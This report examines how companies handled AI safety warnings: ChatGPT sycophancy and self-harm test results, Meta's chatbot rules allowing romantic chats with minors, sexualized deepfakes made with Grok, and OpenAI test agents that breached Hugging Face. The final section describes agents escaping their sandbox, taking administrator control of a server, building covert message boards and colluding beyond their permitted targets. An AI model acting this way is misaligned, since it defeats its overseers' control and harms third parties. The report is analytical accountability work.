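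There is less evidence about flattery. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May and August 2026, and neither system card has a section on sycophancy, although the GPT-5 card had one. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally. Both cards include simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance, a closely related problem. OpenAI hasn't published a sycophancy score for these models or the score that would stop a launch, so outsiders can't check this part of the promise.

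Other evidence on flattery in 2026 is thin. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users complain that ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever, but the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. A Russian article by Vladimir Gubailovsky, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. The study covers language models in general, so this finding may not apply to ChatGPT.

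OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports that the new model's score for emotional reliance fell from 0.995 to 0.963, where 1 means that every response followed OpenAI's policy. The drop was not statistically significant, and trials with real users showed no increase in bad responses.

In August, the two kinds of test disagreed more sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the new default model for paying users, with the June version of ChatGPT's default model. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of responses that broke the company's policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI again saw no increase in bad responses in trials with real users, and it launched the model. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the tests disagreed.

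The decision resembles the one in April 2025, since OpenAI again gave reassuring results from real users more weight than a warning from one test. But this time it had better grounds for launching. It had checked real conversations for harmful responses, whereas the A/B test of HH measured only what users liked and how they used the model. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, and the August model did better on them than the model launched in May, which scored 0.839.

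Real conversations about self-harm are rare, however, and OpenAI did not report how many its trial included. If it included only 100, a rise in bad responses from 1% to 3% would mean about two more bad responses, which could easily be chance.

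## Meta's chatbot rules for minors

Several departments at Meta approved written rules that allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages that allowed this in August 2025, after a journalist asked about them. Court records later showed that, in early 2024, senior safety staff had objected to parts of Meta's plans for romantic chatbots.

### What the standards allowed

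Meta's chatbot rules for minors were in a 200-plus-page internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Reuters reviewed the document and published its findings on August 14, 2025. Global News reported those findings in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also tell children they were attractive, and one example listed as acceptable was a compliment to a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

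Staff and contractors used the standards to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots, so the standards affected triage before anyone had reported a problem. A tester who saw a chatbot flirting with a 14-year-old could look up the behaviour, find that the standards allowed it and have nothing to report, and it would never get a severity or a priority. A misjudged rule can therefore hide every fault of a given kind, not just the one fault that a misjudged bug report leaves in the product.

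Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited content that sexualizes children. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta did not revise some other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to share the updated document. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) wrote in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light".

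The separate limit for children under 13 is hard to explain as a slip, even though errors are possible in a 200-page document and the people who approved it may not have read every example closely. Somebody had thought about what a chatbot could say to a child and decided what to allow. The document did include a warning that its standards were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" answers.

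### Who objected and who decided

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained Meta's internal emails and messages about its chatbots. A filing that included some of these documents became public on January 26, 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the documents in the table below. "Under-18 characters" are chatbots that play the part of a minor.

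| Date | Document | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Message from Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Making and marketing romantic under-18 characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible" |
| Same exchange | Reply from Antigone Davis, global safety head | Safety staff should push to block adults from creating such characters |
| February 2024 | Message from an employee whose name is redacted | Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teens, and to stop adults using under-18 characters for romance |
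| February 20, 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress choice and "non-censorship" |
| March 2024 | Messages between two employees | Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and staff were working on romance chatbots that minors could use |
| Not reported | Email from Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Meta's approach was unwise, and sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions |

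The state's lawyers said these documents showed that "Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff". Stone replied that the state was "cherry-picking documents". He said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

The documents support each side on a different point. Sinha and Davis wanted to stop adults from creating romantic under-18 characters, and Zuckerberg reportedly agreed, so the state's summary is too broad. But the staff who wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off were overruled. One of them wrote that they had "pushed hard" for the control and that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision". Stone's reply did not address this disagreement.

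That message is indirect evidence of what Zuckerberg decided. An employee was repeating what the group's leaders had said about him, and leaders sometimes use a chief executive's name to end an argument. The filing cited no message or memo that Zuckerberg wrote himself. The documents Reuters described also give no reason for refusing parental controls. The principle of choice doesn't obviously explain the refusal, because an off switch would have given parents a choice.

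Zuckerberg's reported instructions ruled out "explicit" conversations with younger teens but not the "romantic or sensual" ones that the standards allowed, so a team could follow both. Neither set of documents shows whether the people who approved the standards were trying to carry out his instructions.

The instruction on under-18 characters may also have had little effect. In April 2025, more than a year after the chatbots' release, The Wall Street Journal found overtly sexualized underage characters among them. If Zuckerberg did give the instruction, this is a case of decoupling.

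A fuller set of messages might show whether the state's selection was unfair. According to *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*, New Mexico told the court that Meta had refused to produce all its internal records on the chatbots, and Meta's lawyers argued that the records were not relevant to the case.

### What the courts decided

In March 2026, New Mexico won its case against Meta when a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, $375 million in total. The verdict doesn't settle who at Meta approved what, because the jurors had to decide whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. Most of the case concerned social media, not chatbots.

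Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury and ruled in August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) devotes three paragraphs to chatbot interactions. Biedscheid observed that Meta had spent much of both trials describing how teenagers got around its age checks and other safety tools, yet had "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as instructed. He concluded that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

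His reasoning applies to triage generally. A team may give a flaw low priority because it appears only when users break the rules. But if the team knows that many users break the rules, it should expect the flaw to appear often.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor, which goes further than Sinha and Davis proposed in January 2024.

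The order will be hard to enforce if Meta can't tell who is under 18. Biedscheid thought the company could determine the ages of users near 18 fairly easily, but that doing so for users near 13 would be far harder, partly because federal privacy law restricts the collection of younger children's data. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) noted in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for introducing the measures. Meta said it would appeal. Its obligations last five years, and that period pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond.

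That same month, Meta settled a larger case, in which more than 50 attorneys general accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. A federal judge in Oakland approved the agreement on August 26. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the maximum payment at $17.2 billion over ten years. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives about $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas.

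The settlement limits teenagers' daily use and blocks the apps at night. But Torrez said it lacked the "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" that New Mexico had won (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Torrez was already drafting state legislation on chatbots before the Oakland trial began.

In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to accept the same limits, because teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Teenagers might likewise leave Meta's companion chatbots for those of a less careful company. That risk is a good reason for industry-wide rules, but it hardly justifies letting Meta's chatbots flirt with children until such rules exist.

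### Which changes shipped

The table lists Meta's main known changes to its chatbots for minors, with the press reports and legal events around the same time.

| Date | Change | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children | Reuters had sent questions earlier that month |
| January 2026 | Removed teenagers' access to AI companions until a new version was ready | New Mexico's trial was about two weeks away, and the staff messages became public the following week |
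| July 2026 | Announced alerts to parents if a teenager's AI chats suggest a risk of suicide | A jury had ruled against Meta in March, and the second trial had ended in May |
| October 2026 | Added parental supervision to the Meta AI app | Meta had lost the second trial and settled the larger case in August |

ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reported the July announcement. Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) says the October tools let parents see the topics their children ask about, but not the conversations. Parents will therefore know, for example, that a child discussed relationships, but not whether the chatbot gave advice or flirted. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that the tools are available worldwide and that parents can also restrict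 what their teenagers do in the app.

None of these changes came soon after the staff warnings. Meta removed the passages on romance 19 months after Sinha's message, and the October tools arrived 31 months after employees discussed the rejected parental controls. The warnings may still have helped, because staff who had already argued for a control could have had a design ready when their leaders wanted one.

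The evidence that outside pressure caused a change is strongest for August 2025, because Meta confirmed it removed the passages after receiving questions. For the other changes, the timing is only suggestive. New Mexico's lawsuit began in December 2023, before the companions launched, so Meta made every change to them while the case was under way. Engineers may also have started work on the October tools long before the August settlement. Biedscheid found that Meta had made "significant improvements to adolescent protections" on its platforms during the litigation, but he did not say the lawsuit caused them. He forbade Meta to weaken the minimum protections in his order without the state's agreement or the court's permission.

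### Automating risk reviews

Three months before the chatbot standards became public, Meta was automating most of its product risk reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports, based on internal documents obtained by the American broadcaster NPR, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The rollout sped up in April and May 2025.

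Previously, human risk assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, an AI system then gives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met these requirements before launching. Human review is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those the product team wants more feedback on.

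Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results, and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, said the aim was to "simplify decision-making". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, agreed that companies that want both speed and quality will need more AI, with people checking it. There is a good case for this, because if Meta automated 90% of the work and kept the same number of reviewers, the reviewers could spend ten times as long on each remaining project. Software should also be more consistent than reviewers, who might judge identical questionnaires differently.

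Current and former employees worried about who would now make the judgements. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible" because reviewers "provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong".

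The documents also showed that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety and risks to young people. This could be consistent with automating only low-risk decisions, since even in a sensitive area some changes carry little risk, such as changing the colour of a button in a teenager's account. But under the new process, the team that wants to launch a change often judges whether it is small.

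Law again made a difference in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms. An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data for EU users.

The protection the audits offer depends on how Meta chooses what to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system approves 900 changes a year and that nine of them are seriously unsafe. If auditors check a random 10% of the approvals, they will find about one of the nine on average and have a 39% chance of finding none. They would probably do better by concentrating on changes that affect children.

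An audit would also miss a problem that the company's rules allow. If the software had applied the chatbot standards as they stood at the start of August 2025, it would have approved a flirtatious chatbot for teenagers, and an auditor using the same standards would have agreed. Human reviewers had also approved those standards, but a person can object to a rule, as Sinha and Davis objected to Meta's plans.

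## Image generation in xAI's Grok

Between December 31, 2025 and January 8, 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X. At least 1.8 million were probably sexualized images of women, many made from photos of real people who had not consented. Former employees say that X's safety teams had warned managers about this danger, and that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. X says it started its crisis procedure on December 28, but xAI did not put technical limits on the feature until 11 days later.

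### How photo editing reached X

The fullest record of the release is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which draws on written answers from both companies. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has owned both X and xAI since February 2026. People can use Grok privately inside X or through its own app and website. They can also tag the @Grok account in a thread on X, and the account replies publicly.

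Grok gained the ability to generate images in August 2024. In March 2025, xAI let people request images by tagging @Grok, and about a month later they could also ask it to edit existing ones. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving a real person's face. On December 23 and 24, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button sent users to Grok's website. Because Grok could already edit images, someone who reviewed only this last change would have seen a new button for an existing feature.

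Before releasing a product, a company may write a privacy impact assessment, which describes how the product could harm people's privacy and what the company will do about it. X wrote one for Grok's previous image model and didn't update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It told the commissioner that this account merely gave people "an alternative means of access to both existing services simultaneously", meaning image generation and posting. But the account posted images where everyone in the thread could see them, which makes a fake nude far more damaging.

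xAI's assessment did mention that people might use Grok to make images for blackmail or sexual exploitation. Given its safeguards, xAI rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) as a "low" risk. It did not consider what would happen if large numbers of users did this at once. Grok posted about 35,000 images a day in the nine days before December 31 and about 490,000 a day in the next nine, so a rating that rested on occasional misuse no longer meant much.

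The rating may have been wrong even before the surge. One person who worked on Grok's image generator told The Washington Post that requests to "undress" people had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. If the estimate is roughly right, xAI staff could see that the safeguards often failed.

### How many images, and who counted them

Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) published two counts of such images, one by The New York Times and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had examined the start of the surge.

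| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | December 31 – January 8 | Sexualized images of women | 525,000 images | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 20,000 random images | 65%, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | December 25 – January 1 | People in underwear, bikinis or similar | Over 20,000 images | 53% of images of people; no total |

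The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center counted anyone in swimwear as sexualized, which partly explains its higher figure. Neither organization determined whether the people shown had consented, so 3 million is not a count of victims. The trend may have begun with adult performers who asked Grok for pictures of themselves to use as advertising.

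The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000. For a random sample of that size, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Misjudged ages could add further error.

These counts leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. When the Canadian commissioner asked how many harmful deepfakes the app and website had produced, xAI said it had no reliable way to tell.

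### What xAI said about its safeguards

Both companies told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had safeguards before December. xAI's rules banned pornographic depictions of people and any sexualization of children. Its filters checked requests and finished images, partly by looking for keywords such as "child". It also compared images with lists of known child abuse material, though this method can't detect an image that Grok has just generated.

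Some people, whom the companies call "adversarial users", got around the filters with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN report by Gold, describes 50,000 requests that AI Forensics examined, in which words like "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were very common. A simple keyword filter could have stopped many of those requests, so evasion is only part of the explanation.

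Musk also said that when "adversarial hacking" happened, "we fix the bug immediately". He said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, but many of the complaints were about children in bikinis or underwear. On January 3 he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In Canada, xAI and X similarly argued that users bore the main responsibility. The commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool and ran it as a business.

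News reports also quoted an apology from Grok for an image of two young girls. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked the chatbot to write the apology, and found no official acknowledgement from xAI, X or Musk. Because the apology came from a chatbot, its claim that xAI was reviewing the problem is not evidence of what the company was doing.

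Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can make a model check for children in an image and then behave more cautiously, but that such checks slow the model down, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. These drawbacks might justify a filter that misses a little when the images are landscapes or cartoons, but they are a weak reason to let strangers edit a child's photo in public.

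### Each restriction and what came before it

The table sets the companies' measures beside outside events. The companies' dates come mostly from what they told the Canadian commissioner.

| Date | X and xAI | Governments and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| December 28 | Start the crisis procedure and search for images to remove | |
| January 1–5 | An xAI employee says the team is looking at tighter guardrails | India orders a review of Grok, French ministers alert prosecutors, and Britain's regulator gives X until January 9 to explain itself |
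| January 8 | Limit @Grok's image tools to paying users; xAI says it also blocked sexualized deepfakes there | |
| January 9–12 | | US senators ask Apple and Google to remove both apps, Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and Britain opens an investigation |
| January 14 | Ban edits that put real people in revealing clothing; xAI says it extended its block to the app and website | California opens an investigation |
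| January 15–22 | Give X's safety staff stricter guidelines | Canada opens an investigation and the Philippines blocks Grok |
| By March 19 | Limit Grok Imagine to paying users in the app and on the website | |

If X's date of December 28 is right, the repair work began before regulators stepped in, but both sets of technical limits came after. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, contacted X on January 5. The first limits came one day before Ofcom's deadline, and the second set came two days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Engineers may simply have needed that long to build the filters.

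X and xAI could have switched off photo editing while they worked on new filters. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update four days after launch, but X and xAI left editing on @Grok open to everyone for 11 days. The Center's estimated 3 million sexualized images all date from those days. The commissioner called the response "insufficient and untimely", although X's updated privacy assessment had cited the same incident as evidence that its response procedure worked.

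Apple could stop a release, because xAI needs its approval for each new version of the iPhone app. In a letter to US senators, quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Apple said it found in January that the X app had "substantially resolved its violations", but that it rejected the new Grok app and warned that it might remove Grok from the store. Apple's rejection made the problem launch-blocking for xAI, and Apple approved a version only after xAI made more changes. Apple had an interest in sounding strict, because the senators had asked it to remove both apps and it never removed them.

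### Whether the restrictions worked

The restrictions reduced the number of revealing images that Grok produced publicly. By January 13 and 14, close to 10% of the images that AI Forensics sampled showed people in minimal clothing, down from over half. Most of this drop came before the January 14 ban, so the paywall probably helped, and fading interest may have too. X told the commissioner in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but did not give the total.

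xAI told the commissioner that it had protected the private versions of Grok, on the app and website, starting on January 14. Eight days later, Conger and colleagues reported that the limits did not extend to either. They found that even on X, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok sometimes made sexualized images even after they warned it that the person had not consented. It also edited photos after they told it that the people shown were abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused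 similar requests. A test by a few reporters looking for failures can't show how often ordinary users get such images, but the refusals by three competitors suggest that a company could block these requests if it wanted to.

In June, the Canadian commissioner concluded that X and xAI had added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that the safeguards worked. The companies refused to suspend Grok Imagine in the meantime but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described images still online. Some of these could predate the restrictions, so they are better evidence about removal than about whether Grok was still generating such images.

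Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, with no finding on Grok. By then the regulator had found a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography on X, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it.

### Who could have said no

X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, according to CNN's sources. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two of them said X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. Two also said those teams found it hard to work out whom to contact at xAI. If these accounts are right, hiring more people at X would have produced more warnings without giving anyone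 the power to act on them.

Two of the Post's sources also said that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. But xAI's team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and may not have been responsible for photo editing. Its size is therefore better evidence of xAI's general priorities than of what went wrong in December.

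Three senior people left xAI that month, shortly before the surge: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a safety team for post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Neither news report gives their reasons for leaving. Around the same time, Musk told a meeting that he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine, according to one anonymous source in Gold's report. @Grok had been editing photos since about April, while all three still held these jobs, so their absence may have slowed the response but doesn't explain why the feature existed.

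Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety efforts, left in February. Fortune's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close to the team. Other former staff were harsher. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes one as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". That is an exaggeration, since xAI had filters, written rules and at least a small team.

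Musk rejected the idea that safety needs its own department. In a post quoted by CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, he wrote that "everyone's job is safety" and pointed to Tesla and SpaceX as companies that make safe products without a large safety department. He was partly right, since several departments approved Meta's chatbot rules and the rules were still unsafe for children. But even if safety is everyone's job, someone still needs the power to stop a launch.

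An earlier episode suggests that xAI sometimes relied on the public to catch mistakes. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025) reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it. xAI reversed the change at once, and Babuschkin said "the system is working as it should". Relying on the public can work for a bad line in a prompt, but a fake nude of a real person has already done harm by the time the public notices it.

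Musk also had commercial reasons to resist limits. According to two of the Post's sources, he promoted a metric called "user active seconds", which measures how long people talk to Grok and, unlike OpenAI's daily-user target, directly rewards long conversations. The scandal did not hurt growth at first, as Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December. The Post also obtained a waiver in which staff agreed to work with sexual content, and instructions telling one of Grok's companion characters to be jealous and sexual. These documents show that xAI chose to offer sexual material, but not that anyone chose to allow images of people who had not consented.

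Most of the former staff spoke after the scandal, but some evidence predates it. One X post about Grok undressing women had drawn more than 27 million views in June 2025. CNN cites reporting by The Information, apparently from November, that X staff feared Grok's image tool could spread illegal images. The companies themselves described their privacy assessments to a regulator, so the evidence of gaps in those assessments doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

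In Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), former engineer Devin Kim alleges that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors about Grok's safety and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could present his concerns to its leaders. If his lawsuit makes his messages and slides public, they should show whether photo editing was one of the dangers he raised.

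## The alerts before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's incident responders also investigated two alerts in the two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The test continued after the June alert, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within two days of the July alert.

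### What staff saw and what they decided

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from a technical report OpenAI published on August 26. OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

| Date | Who knew | What they found | What they decided |
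|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents with disallowed internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| June 27 | Incident responders, after an alert | Agents in a hacking test were probing OpenAI's research network and using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5–6 | Incident responders, after an outage | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
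| July 7 | OpenAI does not say | | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | The breach of Hugging Face was under way | Tests continued |
| July 19–20 | Incident responders, after a new alert | Agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems, and probably Hugging Face's | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI doesn't name the team that made the May observation or say whether the team told anyone else, so the problem may never have received a severity or a priority.

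More is known about the June 27 alert. The responders traced it to a particular evaluation and saw that agents were leaving each other messages on a server meant for software packages, and using that server to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test run. The responders may have expected to see hacking in a hacking test, but the agents were supposed to attack only the test's targets, which did not include OpenAI's own network.

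Worse, the responders also missed that agents had gained administrator control of the package server the day before. OpenAI found this out only on July 5, after heavy activity by the agents had caused the server to go down.

The response then was much stronger. Staff opened a security incident, cut off the agents' access and had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours later. They also reported the weakness to the software's maker. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI cleared the message board and believed it had fixed the problem.

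OpenAI's on-call responders had identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". According to the report's dates, all three alerts fell on a weekend, when fewer of the people who could have connected them may have been at work.

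Within a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board. OpenAI's account includes no alert from the days of the breach. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not learn for a week that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

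The alert on July 19 concerned odd activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. Responders made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage.

### The two employees' emails

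Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) republished part of a New York Times report on the exchange, based on emails the Times had seen. The executives replied that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company then added no security measures.

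*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that OpenAI took every safety report and concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He also said that the company had kept improving its security as its models advanced, but now realized it had to improve faster, and that it had slowed some of its AI development. His statements don't address what the executives told the two employees.

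The emails are stronger evidence than most insider accounts, because the reporters read messages written before the breach. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word. But OpenAI has since confirmed the gap they described. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools.

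AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Independent researchers told the Times that they had recently found ways to view employees' internal messages and users' chats, and that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. Pusateri said the company acted immediately on such reports. These complaints concern ordinary security more than the control of AI agents, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI treated warnings in general than of what happened in June.

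### Did each alert look minor?

A responder who sees one odd event has to decide whether to stop the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that one test in 1,000 leads to a serious breach, that the May observation and the June alert are each five times as likely in such a test as in a harmless one, and that the July compromise is 20 times as likely. If a breach would do 20 times as much harm as stopping the test, stopping makes sense when the chance of a breach is above 5%.

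| What the responder knows | Chance of a serious breach |
|---|---|
| Only the May observation | 0.5% |
| Only the June alert | 0.5% |
| Only the July compromise | 2% |
| All three | 33% |

Someone who knows about only one event, even the July compromise, should let the test continue, while someone who knows about all three should stop it. This shows how several sensible decisions can add up to a bad one, although the calculation treats the events as independent. They weren't entirely, since the message board was involved in both the May and June events.

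This explanation works well for May and fairly well for June, but it is weaker for July. Agents with administrator control of a company server are a serious problem, and OpenAI treated them as one, but it wrongly thought that blocking the known weaknesses had dealt with the danger.

OpenAI may have made that mistake because it underrated its models' hacking ability. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* quotes the company's president as writing that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". But Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack.

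Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If several companies misjudged the same danger, the cause probably wasn't just one careless team at OpenAI.

### Did anyone have the whole picture?

Most of the evidence for an ownership problem comes from OpenAI itself. One team saw the internet access in May, on-call responders saw the message board in June, and the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board in July. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone connected these events before the breach.

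OpenAI may have had another clue. In June, moderators of a German wiki began deleting pages that AI agents had been using to message each other. Fortune (2026) reports that the messages stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers who studied the episode inferred that OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. If they are right, somebody at OpenAI knew that agents were communicating outside their tests, though the people who responded to the other alerts may not have known.

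OpenAI employees told the Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. But neither security engineering nor alignment research, the study of whether models behave as their makers intend, fully covered the problem. Security engineers find out how an intruder got in and close the gap, while alignment researchers ask why agents that were supposed to work separately were helping each other, and whether they would do it again.

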